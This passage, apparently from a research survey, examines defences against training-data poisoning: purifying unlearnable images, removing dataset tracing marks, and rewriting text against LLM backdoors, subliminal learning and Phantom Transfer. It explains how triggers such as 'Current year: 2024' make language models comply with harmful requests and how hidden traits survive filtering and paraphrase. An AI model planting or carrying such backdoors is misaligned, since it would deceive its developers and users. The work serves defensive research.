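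*PUREVQ-GAN* reports no adaptive test, although it describes its codebook as a barrier that attackers cannot bypass. Rounding to the nearest code does not weaken an alteration that moves a vector just across the boundary between two codes, and a contributor could search for such alterations. The rounding has no useful gradient, which makes the search harder, but the contributor could use the same workaround as the encoder's training does.

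### Data altered to be useless for training

Purifiers of this kind also work on unlearnable examples, pictures altered so that a model can't learn the task from them. The labels stay correct and the alterations are faint, but they usually cover the whole dataset. In a simple version, every picture in a class, such as cats, gets the same pattern. A network learns the pattern because that is easier than learning what cats look like, and then does badly on ordinary cat pictures, which don't have it.

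Researchers treat such data either as an attack that a saboteur could use to ruin a company's model or as protection that a photographer could use to keep pictures out of one. The same purifier works against both uses, as it does against both backdoors and tracing marks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, take the first view and ask how few clean pictures a defender needs. They train a diffusion model on a clean set 4% the size of the training set, or 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. They enlarge this set by copying its pictures, because rotating or mixing them made the defence fail against some alterations.

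To explain why noise should help, they prove that

∂/∂t KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0

where pₜ and qₜ are the distributions of the altered and clean pictures after noise has been added for time t. More noise never makes the two easier to tell apart by this measure. The same is true of cats and dogs, however, so the theorem can't show that the alteration disappears before the content does.

In practice, it often doesn't, because broad colour shifts survive noise much better than fine patterns. ECLIPSE therefore also turns 40% of the pictures grey at random and adds a little noise at the end. Averaged over eight kinds of alteration on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60% with the diffusion model alone, 70% with only the grey pictures and final noise, and 84% with all three.

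JPEG again comes close to ECLIPSE. With a ninth alteration included, average accuracy was 27% without a defence, 79.5% with JPEG and 83.7% with ECLIPSE. On ImageNet with the same 18-layer network, the two were practically equal, at 61.9% and 62.1%. ECLIPSE has a clearer advantage on unaltered data. It lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 90.4%, while JPEG lowered it to 85.2%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues designed the ninth alteration as an adaptive attack. The attacker knows the design of the diffusion network and the final greying and noise, and optimises the alteration accordingly. Accuracy with ECLIPSE was still 82.6%, but JPEG compression reached 81.0% on the same data. The attacker also didn't optimise through the actual noising and denoising, so a stronger attack may be possible. ECLIPSE also has trouble with alterations that aren't limited to small pixel changes, such as blurring.

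*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers the same technique from the viewpoint of people who want to protect their pictures. Tools such as Glaze add protection to pictures for anyone, so someone with a few unprotected pictures of the same kind can obtain protected copies of them. A model trained on these before-and-after pairs can learn to remove the protection from other pictures.

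The CIFAR-10 experiments covered nine kinds of protection. Networks trained on the protected pictures reached accuracies of 10% to 24%, compared with 94.0% for unprotected data. Purification with 4,000 pairs restored accuracy to between 92.9% and 93.9%, and just 500 pairs brought it above 93% for seven of the nine. General purifiers, which don't learn from such pairs, mostly reached 83% to 92%. In another test, carried out on one artist's paintings with the artist's consent, ten pairs or fewer were enough to stop two protection tools from spoiling imitations of the style.

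Protection is therefore much weaker for anyone whose unaltered pictures are already public or whose work can be photographed in a gallery. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services check whether users own the pictures they submit, which would make the pairs harder to obtain.

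## Tracing marks and their removal

Unlike unlearnable examples, tracing marks leave the pictures useful for training. Huang and colleagues tried to use Mendata to remove one such mark, radioactive data, in which the owner shifts the pictures of each class slightly in a secret direction in feature space.

### How the mark gets into a model

The last layer of a classifier holds a weight vector wᵢ for each class i. To classify a picture x, the network computes its feature vector φ(x) and picks the class whose weight vector has the largest dot product with φ(x). Training on pictures of class i moves wᵢ towards their feature vectors. If many of those vectors share a small extra component in some direction, wᵢ gains a component in that direction too.

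Sablayrolles and colleagues draw a random direction u for each class, a vector of length 1, and keep it secret. To mark a picture x, they search for an altered picture x̃ that minimises

−(φ(x̃) − φ(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

while no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. The term with u rewards moving the features in the secret direction. The other terms keep the pixels and the features close to the original. The search adjusts the pixels by gradient descent and regularly rounds them to whole numbers, since image files store nothing finer. It also averages over random crops, so that the mark survives data augmentation.

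To test a model, the owner measures the cosine similarity between u and the weights w for the same class:

c = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine c is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model never saw the marked pictures, u is a random direction relative to w, so in d dimensions c has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. A ResNet-18 describes each picture with 512 numbers, so the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 400,000 tries.

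This calculation needs no assumption about how the company trained its model, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of u. Backdoors give weaker proof. When Sablayrolles and colleagues blended a faint noise pattern into one class, the trained model was more confident on about 90% of pictures with the pattern. But any similar noise had the same effect, so the owner couldn't have shown that the model had learned from that particular pattern.

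### Adding up the evidence from many classes

A single class may show only a slight lean towards its secret direction. The owner therefore combines the p-values p₁, …, p_k from all k classes with Fisher's method:

Z = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

Without marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a Z at least as large as the one observed.

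The same faint mark is much easier to detect in a dataset with many classes. Suppose every class gives p = 0.2, which is weak evidence on its own. With ten classes, Z is 32.2 and the combined p-value is about 0.04. With 100 classes, Z is 322 and the combined p-value is about one in ten million.

### Testing a network the owner didn't train

A company that trains its own network gets a different feature space, so the owner can't compare its weights with u directly. The owner first runs ordinary, unmarked pictures through both networks and finds the matrix M that best predicts the company's feature vectors from those of the marking network:

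φ_company(x) ≈ M φ_marking(x)

If W holds the company's class weights, the scores Wφ_company(x) are roughly WMφ_marking(x). The rows of WM lie in the marking network's feature space, so the owner can compare them with the secret directions. Sablayrolles and colleagues print the regression with the two networks swapped, but the step that follows it requires the order used here.

The test can detect the alignment even when the trained network has a different design from the marking network. When 1% of ImageNet was marked using a ResNet-18, the p-value was about one in eight million for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.007 for VGG-16, an older design. The evidence is far stronger when the company reuses the marking network and trains only the last layer, with a p-value of 10⁻³⁸ when 1% of the pictures were marked.

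The weight test requires the weights of the company's model, which the data owner seldom has. The owner can instead compare the model's loss on the marked pictures with its loss on the originals, which the owner has kept. A lower loss on the marked versions suggests that the model was trained on them. On ImageNet, this worked only when at least 20% of the data was marked, and it gives no p-value. The owner can also train a copy of the model on the original model's outputs and apply the weight test to the copy. With 5% of the data marked, this gave a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but it requires many queries and access to the model's full list of probabilities.

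### Where the weight test fails

Tekgul and Asokan (2022) repeated the experiment on smaller datasets in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*. They marked 10% of the pictures in each class and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detection. The 10-, 30- and 50-class sets with 500 pictures per class are subsets of CIFAR-100.

| Classes | Pictures per class | Weight test, p | Weight test aligned on marked pictures, p | Loss on originals minus loss on marked pictures |
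|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 0.002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.171 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.022 |
| 30 | 500 | 0.39 | 0.0006 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.077 |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 500 | 0.00001 | 8 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.277 |

The original weight test failed with 30 classes or fewer at 500 pictures per class, but it worked with ten classes of 5,000 pictures each. This pattern fits Fisher's method, which has fewer p-values to combine when there are fewer classes. Some of the variation is probably chance, though, because when Tekgul and Asokan marked 20% of CIFAR-10 instead of 10%, the evidence got weaker, with p rising from 0.002 to 0.015.

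The loss test gave the right answer every time, even where the weight test failed, which is odd because the weight test uses much more information about the model. Tekgul and Asokan suspected that the alignment step was causing the failures, so they fitted the alignment map M on the marked pictures instead of unmarked ones. The p-values fell sharply, and the test then failed only on the smallest dataset. That dataset had just 500 marked pictures for fitting a map between 512-dimensional spaces, which may be part of the reason.

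The improved test is less rigorous than the original. The p-value is exact only if u is independent of everything else in the calculation, but the marked pictures contain u, so a map fitted on them depends on u. Tekgul and Asokan saw no false alarms on three networks trained on clean CIFAR-10. This is reassuring, but an owner would want to try the test on many more models trained on clean data before relying on a p-value of 10⁻⁷³.

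A company mostly couldn't remove the mark by training a second model to imitate the first. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the pictures marked, the improved test still detected the mark in the imitation, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The loss test no longer detected anything, and the imitation was seven percentage points less accurate.

### What Mendata left of the marks

Unlike copying a model, Mendata changes the training data. Huang and colleagues marked 10% of the images in each class of CIFAR-100 and each of 50 TinyImageNet classes, with a perturbation bound of ε = 10. They made 20 marked versions of each dataset, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and counted how often the weight test gave p < 0.05.

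Without purification, the test detected the marks in all 20 CIFAR-100 models and 19 of the 20 TinyImageNet models. The table shows some results after purification. Each cell gives the number of detections out of 20 for Mendata, random noise and Friendly Noise, in that order, at similar accuracy. A precision of 0.92 is only slightly better than the 0.90 of a randomly chosen reference set.

| Recall | Precision | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
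|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 4 / 10 / 8 | 7 / 11 / 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 / 10 / 12 | 8 / 8 / 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 10 / 12 / 14 | 10 / 13 / 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 4 / 10 / 10 | 7 / 11 / 14 |

At a recall of 0.1, Mendata left two to four detections on CIFAR-100 across the five levels of precision, while the noise methods left eight to 13. On TinyImageNet, Mendata had almost no advantage, leaving seven to eight detections compared with seven to 11 for noise. It did somewhat better with larger reference sets. Over all 15 combinations of precision and recall on TinyImageNet, the owner detected the marks in 41% of models after Mendata, 52% after random noise and 51% after Friendly Noise. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22%, 55% and 59%.

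Removing the marks reduced accuracy from 71% to about 67.6% on CIFAR-100 with a 10% reference set, and from 60.6% to between 56% and 57% on TinyImageNet. These losses were larger than in the poisoning tests. A company that removed the marks to hide its use of someone's pictures would end up with a noticeably worse model.

Mendata also did not remove the marks completely. With a threshold of 0.05, the test should flag about one in 20 models that were not trained on marked data. It flagged five of 120 models trained only on perfectly clean reference sets, which is consistent with that rate. Among 20 such models, four or more detections would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. On CIFAR-100, Mendata with clean reference sets left 11 detections in 60 models, where chance would produce about three. Those runs are not fully independent because they reuse the same 20 marked datasets, but the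 excess is large enough to suggest that some models still carried a trace.

Counting detections at the 0.05 level also hides how strong each one was. An owner who found p = 0.04 would have weak evidence in court, so Mendata may have destroyed more usable evidence than the counts suggest. However, Huang and colleagues used the original weight test. Tekgul and Asokan's improved version found far stronger evidence on unpurified CIFAR-100, and it might find marks that the original test misses after purification.

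It is unclear why Mendata did so much worse on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100. The gap persists when both reference sets are perfectly clean, with 23 detections in 60 on TinyImageNet and 11 in 60 on CIFAR-100. For the experiments where the nearest-neighbour filter chose the reference sets, Huang and colleagues attributed the gap to cleaner selections on CIFAR-100, but that can't be the whole explanation.

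Making the marks fainter didn't help the owner. At ε = 5, the test still detected them in all 20 CIFAR-100 models trained on unpurified data, but in only five after Mendata purified the data, about the same as at ε = 10. At ε = 2, it detected them in eight models without purification and in none with it.

Sablayrolles and colleagues claimed only that their marks survive "blind" changes, such as a different network or training procedure. They left it to later work to defend the marks against someone who knows about them.

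### Secret keys for image models

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes a mark that an owner can detect from a model's answers alone, while still getting an exact p-value. The owner first makes secret keys, each a picture of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label. A model would normally give that label to that noise only by chance.

The owner then uses gradient matching, the technique behind the targeted poisons described earlier, to plant the keys without including them in the published data. For a key labelled "goldfish", the owner alters some ordinary goldfish pictures so that training on them changes the weights roughly as training on the key itself would.

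To test a model, the owner submits the keys and checks whether the right label for each is among the model's top ten answers. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a model that never saw the data has a 1% chance of passing on each key. With ten keys, the probability of passing on at least eight by luck is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet with ε = 16. When the owner and the company used the same network design and augmentation, the trained models got 87.5% of the keys right on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. With a tenth as many altered pictures, the keys were practically undetectable.

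The p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ comes from combining the p-values of four trained models with Fisher's method. In practice, a data owner usually has one suspect model, so the p-value would be closer to the example's 10⁻¹⁵. The four models were also tested on the same keys. Models with similar training might respond similarly to the same noise picture even if none of them were trained on the marked data. If so, their p-values aren't independent and Fisher's method overstates the evidence.

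This matters most when the company's network differs from the owner's. When the owner made the marks on a small ResNet and the company trained a small or medium vision transformer, each of the four models got one key in ten right. For one model, this result gives p = 0.096, which is too weak to prove anything. The published combined value of about 0.016 is lower only because it treats the four models as independent evidence.

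Bouaziz and colleagues also ran three poison detectors on the marked data. One flagged 7.7% of all pictures and 6.9% of the marked ones, and the others did little better at telling marked pictures from unmarked ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the marks are hard to detect. But a purifier doesn't have to detect the marks to remove them, and the paper's main experiments don't include one. The marks could well be vulnerable to purifiers, because they depend on gradient matching, which noise and generative purifiers disrupted in several of the poisoning tests.

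### Marks in text

A writer can't change a word by a few per cent, so marks for language models work differently. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of secret keys to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Here, a key is a prompt of random tokens (words or pieces of words) paired with a random response. The owner adds passages to the dataset that cause a model to learn the response, although the passages contain neither the prompt nor the response.

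The owner again creates the passages by gradient matching. Because tokens are discrete, the owner can't adjust them directly by gradient descent. Instead, the algorithm assigns every possible token a probability at each position in the passage. It gives the model a mixture of tokens weighted by these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities until the gradient resembles the one that the secret prompt and response would produce. Finally, it draws actual tokens from those probabilities.

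The owner's test counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and the top 20 predictions, each token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of matching by luck. Bouaziz and colleagues planted four secrets with five-token responses in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, which requires around 17 of the 20 response tokens to match. The added passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks.

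The marks carry over between models of different sizes. For a suspect model with 135 million weights, passages made on a model of the same size gave p = 0.0008, and passages made on the 1.4-billion-weight model gave p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But the owner needs to know how the company's model splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the marks work with a different tokeniser.

A more serious weakness is that the added passages are gibberish. A standard quality classifier, of the kind developers use to filter web text, rated every one of them as low quality. Routine cleaning can therefore remove the mark even if no one knows it is there.

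*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with SPECTRA, a mark made of ordinary readable text. Before publishing a document, the owner has a language model write ten paraphrases. A separate model then scores how predictable each paraphrase is, based on its least predictable tokens. The owner publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's and keeps the original private.

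Training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. The owner therefore computes, for each document,

r = (score of the published paraphrase) / (score of the private original)

on both the suspect model and the scoring model. The scores are negative and rise towards zero with training. If both versions start at −2.0 and training raises the paraphrase to −1.6, r falls from 1 to 0.8. A paired t-test over all the documents checks whether r is lower on the suspect model than on the scoring model, which hasn't seen the paraphrases.

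Shetty and colleagues mixed sets of 500 marked documents into five billion tokens of other text and continued training a 410-million-weight model on the mixture. Their p-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² for scientific papers to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for Hacker News posts. They counted only p-values below 0.0001 as detections, because a false accusation could have serious legal consequences.

The test also needs that strict threshold because its p-values can be too low for a model that hasn't seen the marked text. Before the same model had seen any of that text, its four p-values were 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. If they were accurate, three or more out of four would fall below 0.05 only about once in 2,000 tries. The test assumes that a model that hasn't seen the marked text would give the same average ratio as the scoring model, but two different models may not. A SPECTRA p-value is therefore a useful score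 but, unlike a p-value from the tests with random keys, doesn't give a true false-alarm rate.

SPECTRA also requires owners to publish a machine's paraphrase in place of their own words, which many writers would refuse to do. Human judges gave the paraphrases at least 4 out of 5 for meaning in 98% of cases but for structure in only 74%, and conversational text did worst. The main experiments don't include any attempt to remove the mark.

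### The owner's case and the curator's

The argument for leaving marks in place is that owners have little other evidence that their photographs or articles were used, since companies often don't disclose their training data. The marks described here barely affect a model's accuracy, so a company that had permission to use the data would lose almost nothing by keeping them. On this view, removing a mark destroys evidence of unauthorized use. It also does lasting harm, because an owner whose test finds nothing can't tell whether the company never used the data or used it and removed the mark.

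Curators can argue that nobody should have to train on data that a stranger has secretly altered. A curator who discovers hidden changes in some pictures has only the contributor's word that they are harmless. Data taggants and targeted poisons are made with the same gradient-matching technique, but they differ in what the contributor makes the model learn. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to plant harmful behaviour in a language model. A purifier that spared anything resembling a tracing mark would give attackers an obvious way to disguise their poisons.

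Many curators are entitled to use their data. A hospital that buys a licensed set of scans may want to remove hidden alterations before it trains a diagnostic model, and doing so destroys no evidence of unauthorized use. But a company that scraped images without permission could use the same software to avoid detection.

Huang and colleagues briefly justify publishing Mendata as a way for researchers to test how robust tracing marks are. This argument is common in computer security, and it has some force here. Owners who rely on a fragile mark are worse off if they don't know it is fragile, and a company that wanted to remove marks could already have tried adding noise. But the benefit depends on designers of new marks running the test, and Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try Mendata on data taggants, the newer image mark described here.

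Some of the conflict would ease if the mark weren't the only evidence. A curator could keep the unpurified files and a record of where each came from, so that someone could check them if an owner had a plausible complaint. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a neutral arbiter, such as one appointed by a court, test models that owners can't examine themselves. The arbiter could also inspect the curator's records. Honest curators could then purify their data without destroying evidence, but this wouldn't help with a company that keeps no records.

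## Rewriting text before training a language model

Mendata makes small changes to pixels, but text can't change by such small amounts because no token lies halfway between "good" and "great". A language model converts each token into a vector, so a curator could compute which way to move that vector to improve the data. However, the result would almost never match a real token, and the nearest real one might spoil the sentence. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) note that this limit also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a signal in text than in a picture.

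Curators can instead have another language model, the rewriter, paraphrase each untrusted text in full, which removes many of the contributor's exact words. This method resembles PureVQ-GAN, which redraws a picture from a short description of it.

### Rewriting with harmless examples at hand

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, introduced the closest counterpart to matching against a reference set. In their method, open-book benign rewriting, the rewriter sees harmless examples while it works on each untrusted text:

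1. The curator runs a trusted collection of texts through an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
2. For each untrusted sample, the curator finds the three trusted texts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the sample's.
3. The rewriter receives those three texts, the sample and a fixed set of instructions. The instructions tell it that an attacker has put harmful content into the sample and ask for a short, safe version.
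4. The rewritten sample replaces the original. The trainer then fine-tunes a model on the new data, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

The trusted collection serves as the reference set, and the embedding model serves as the feature extractor. But the method never measures the distance between the trusted and untrusted data, so it can't detect when something has become too common across the untrusted set. It also doesn't check whether the rewritten text is closer to the trusted texts. Halloran and Bhatt assumed that their trusted collection, the public dataset UltraFeedback, was harmless. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who tested contaminated reference sets, they didn't test a contaminated collection.

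### What the guarantee assumes

Halloran and Bhatt prove that the examples make a harmless result more likely. They treat the rewriter as if it were always in one of two hidden modes, benign (B) or malicious (M), and apply Bayes' theorem:

p(B | with examples) / p(M | with examples) = [p(examples | B) / p(examples | M)] × p(B | without) / p(M | without)

Suppose a rewriter shown no examples has 4 to 1 odds (80%) of being in its benign mode. If harmless examples are 1.5 times as likely in the benign mode as in the malicious one, showing it these examples raises the odds to 6 to 1 (86%). The rewriter should then write harmless text more often.

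The proof requires that the examples affect the output only by changing these odds, but a real rewriter might also copy phrases from them. It also requires that harmless examples be more likely in the benign mode. Halloran and Bhatt infer this from the examples' source, but it depends on how the particular network responds, which they would have to measure. Finally, they assume that the benign mode is at least as likely as the malicious one to produce harmless text. This shows only that the examples don't make the output worse. The strict improvement they claim requires the benign mode to be more likely than the malicious one to produce harmless text.

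Even with stronger assumptions, the improvement could be tiny, since a rise from 80% to 80.01% would satisfy the theorem. The proof doesn't require the examples to resemble the sample, so it would apply equally to three random harmless texts. The theorem also covers only single rewritten texts, not what a model learns from thousands of them together.

### Tests on visible poisons

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Halloran and Bhatt planted five backdoors in four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. The triggers, which included the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024", were meant to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Half of the 800 training samples were poisoned. Another test used no trigger. Its training set had 5,000 samples, 2% of which were openly harmful instructions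 intended to weaken the model's refusals in general.

The table gives the average attack success rate over the four models:

| Treatment of the training data | Backdoors | Harmful samples, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Safety instructions, no examples | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Safety instructions and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Rewriting the data produced most of the improvement against the backdoors, and the examples added only another 10 points. Against attacks without a trigger, the examples produced nearly all of the improvement, and plain paraphrase did little, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful instruction is still harmful.

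An attack success rate of 31% is far from complete protection. Before poisoning, the four models complied with 13% of the harmful requests in the test that used no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt give no comparable rate for the backdoor tests on models fine-tuned on clean data, so the triggers might not have caused all of the remaining 31%.

It is also unclear how the examples help. If the rewriter copies harmless material from them into the samples, the method may partly work as extra safety training. A useful comparison would be to leave the samples unchanged and add the same harmless texts to the training data, but Halloran and Bhatt didn't try this.

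They also did not test a contributor who adapts to the defense, which would be easy in this setup. The rewriter, the embedding model and the trusted collection are all public, and the rewriter always picks its most likely next token, so the same input should give the same output. A contributor could run the whole procedure on many candidate poisons and submit those that survive. A curator could make this harder by keeping the trusted collection private or adding randomness to the rewriting.

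To test whether rewriting lowers data quality, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a set of instructions and answers without planted poison, and fine-tuned the same four models on it. Compared with training on the original data, average scores on seven standard benchmarks were unchanged for one model and 0.4% to 2.4% higher for the others. However, most of these benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so they would hardly show whether the rewriter had removed a rare fact or a line of working code from the data. The rewriter's output limit of 256 tokens would also cut long documents short.

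Rewriting added little time at this scale. Fine-tuning and testing an 8-billion-parameter model took 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 4.7 without. CleanGen, a defence that checks tokens as the trained model generates text, took 33.7 minutes and left an average backdoor success rate of 49%.

### Traits with no visible trace

The rewriter in these tests could remove harmful content, but it would have no such target in subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite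 animal, the student sometimes showed the teacher's preference for cats.

One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes unrelated ones more likely. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. When the student learns to imitate those digits, its preference for cats may also increase. Other researchers traced the transfer to the tokens on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. When they left those tokens out of the fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

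Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to be a dependable channel. They studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a matrix of weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

where A and B are thin matrices, r (the rank) limits how complicated the addition can be, and α sets its size. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A student fine-tuned with one system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% with none. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

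This is somewhat reassuring, because a contributor normally controls neither the rank nor the prompt. But Cloud and colleagues also found reliable transfer in GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so LoRA may not explain every case.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried paraphrase as a defence and found that many students still acquired the trait. They paraphrased only the prompts, though, and the student learns to reproduce the answers, so this says little about thorough rewriting. Their own defence changes the training instead. It penalises the student for moving away from the original model:

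loss = ordinary loss + λ(t)·KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ(t) is highest during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. On worked solutions to maths problems, the penalty reduced the average rise in the trait's probability from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points, and the gain in maths accuracy from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Only the trainer can run this defence, and it worked less well when the penalty was applied late in training.

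### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning has mostly required a teacher and student that start from the same weights. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues describe a version that also works between unrelated models. They told a teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, in as few words as possible.

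Draganov and colleagues discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom, or that another model, GPT-5-mini, rated as even slightly favourable to the target in any of three readings. The remaining data looked like it was meant to teach a model to be brief. One sample converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

They fine-tuned four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) on this data, then asked each one 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite country". The students named the target 51% of the time on average over 32 combinations of teacher, student and target. Students trained instead on brief answers from a teacher with no such instruction named it 0.25% of the time.

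The defences were stronger than a real curator could expect to have. An informed judge, again a language model, received a description of the attack, the name of the target and a list of things to look for. It removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the samples, including one that named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*. As a separate defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer. Each cell in the table shows how often, as a percentage, students of the Gemma teacher named the target after removal of a random tenth of the data, after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing, in that order.

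| Target | GPT-4.1 | Average of the four students |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 / 66 / 44 | 63 / 55 / 41 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 / 64 / 60 | 82 / 72 / 50 |
| Stalin | 33 / 22 / 8 | 36 / 26 / 16 |
| United Kingdom | 50 / 56 / 44 | 42 / 38 / 37 |
| All four | 57 / 52 / 39 | 56 / 48 / 36 |

Each result for a single student comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so a difference of 10 points in the GPT-4.1 column could easily be chance. The averages are more reliable. Paraphrase lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and target, and by more than a third on average. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions for the two GPT models marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrase, but they are right that it didn't stop the attack.

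Filters that look for unusual activity inside a model did no better. Draganov and colleagues even trained a classifier on real poisoned samples for all four targets. It prevented the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the model still named the other three targets between 34% and 56% of the time.

The attack has limits. When Draganov and colleagues tried it with 30 public figures, the success rate rose by 20 points or more for only eight of them, even on the most susceptible student. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso. The poison could also noticeably damage the student. After training on the poisoned Gemma answers, GPT-4.1 scored between 50% and 64% on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions, compared with 70% after training on the clean ones. But a curator without a clean version of the same data might not recognise the lower score as a warning,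 and poisoned answers from GPT-4.1 itself did the model little or no such damage.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the trait. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn the same associations between wording and subject from ordinary text, such as the phrases that admirers of a politician tend to use. But they say in a post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, that they can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target. When they altered a teacher model's internal activity to make it praise the target openly, its answers transferred the trait less well than the subtle ones.

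### Filtering at low poison rates

All the samples in the main Phantom Transfer tests came from the poisoned teacher. Xue and colleagues found that filters can also fail when fewer than 1% of the samples are poisoned. Their attack, SteganoBackdoor, makes a classifier give a chosen label when a particular name or phrase (the trigger) appears in the input. The poisoned sentences read naturally and don't contain the trigger. After several filters had screened the data together, the backdoor still worked on more than half of the inputs containing the trigger in every setting of their main comparison.

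The main tests didn't include rewriting, which might do better. SteganoBackdoor's effect depends on the combination of tokens in each poisoned sentence, and it works only on models that split text into tokens the way the attacker planned for. A paraphrase would replace many of those tokens, which gives some reason to expect the attack to be fragile, as Liu and colleagues found image poisons to be, but this would need testing.

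### Would harmless examples have stopped Phantom Transfer?

Halloran and Bhatt present rewriting as a success, and Draganov and colleagues present paraphrase as a failure. The results for plain paraphrase are closer than that suggests:

| | Backdoors (Halloran and Bhatt) | Harmful samples (Halloran and Bhatt) | Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Complying with harmful requests when a trigger appears | Complying with harmful requests in general | Naming a chosen target as a favourite |
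| Poison visible in the samples | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Share poisoned | 50% | 2% | 100% |
| Rewriter | Open model, 8 billion weights | The same | GPT-5.1-mini |
| Success, no rewriting → paraphrase | 75% → 41% | 69% → 62% | 56% → 36% |
| Success with harmless examples | 31% | 31% | Not tested |

Paraphrasing removed a little under half of the backdoors' effect and a little over a third of Phantom Transfer's. The two groups mainly disagree about how much of the effect must remain for a defence to count as a failure. Their studies also differ in the planted behaviour, the poison rate and the rewriter, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most.

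Harmless examples would probably have helped less against Phantom Transfer, because they worked best where the rewriter had to recognise harmful content and replace it. An answer of "59°" contains nothing harmful, so a rewriter that already treats it as benign will probably leave it unchanged. In terms of Halloran and Bhatt's proof, the odds of the benign mode are already very high, and the examples can barely raise them.

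The clean examples might still help if the rewriter imitated their style closely enough to erase the teacher's characteristic wording. At the extreme, a trusted model could write new answers without using the teacher's at all. That should remove any manipulation in the teacher's answers, but it would also discard any knowledge in them that the trusted model lacks. A curator who wants that knowledge has to keep some of the teacher's choices.

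A curator could also mix trusted samples into the training data. Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Draganov and colleagues report that an equal mixture of clean samples and their most potent poisons had no effect. An attacker who supplies a few per cent of the data would therefore probably fail. But people who train one model on another's answers often take the whole dataset from a single teacher, so all of their data could realistically be poisoned.

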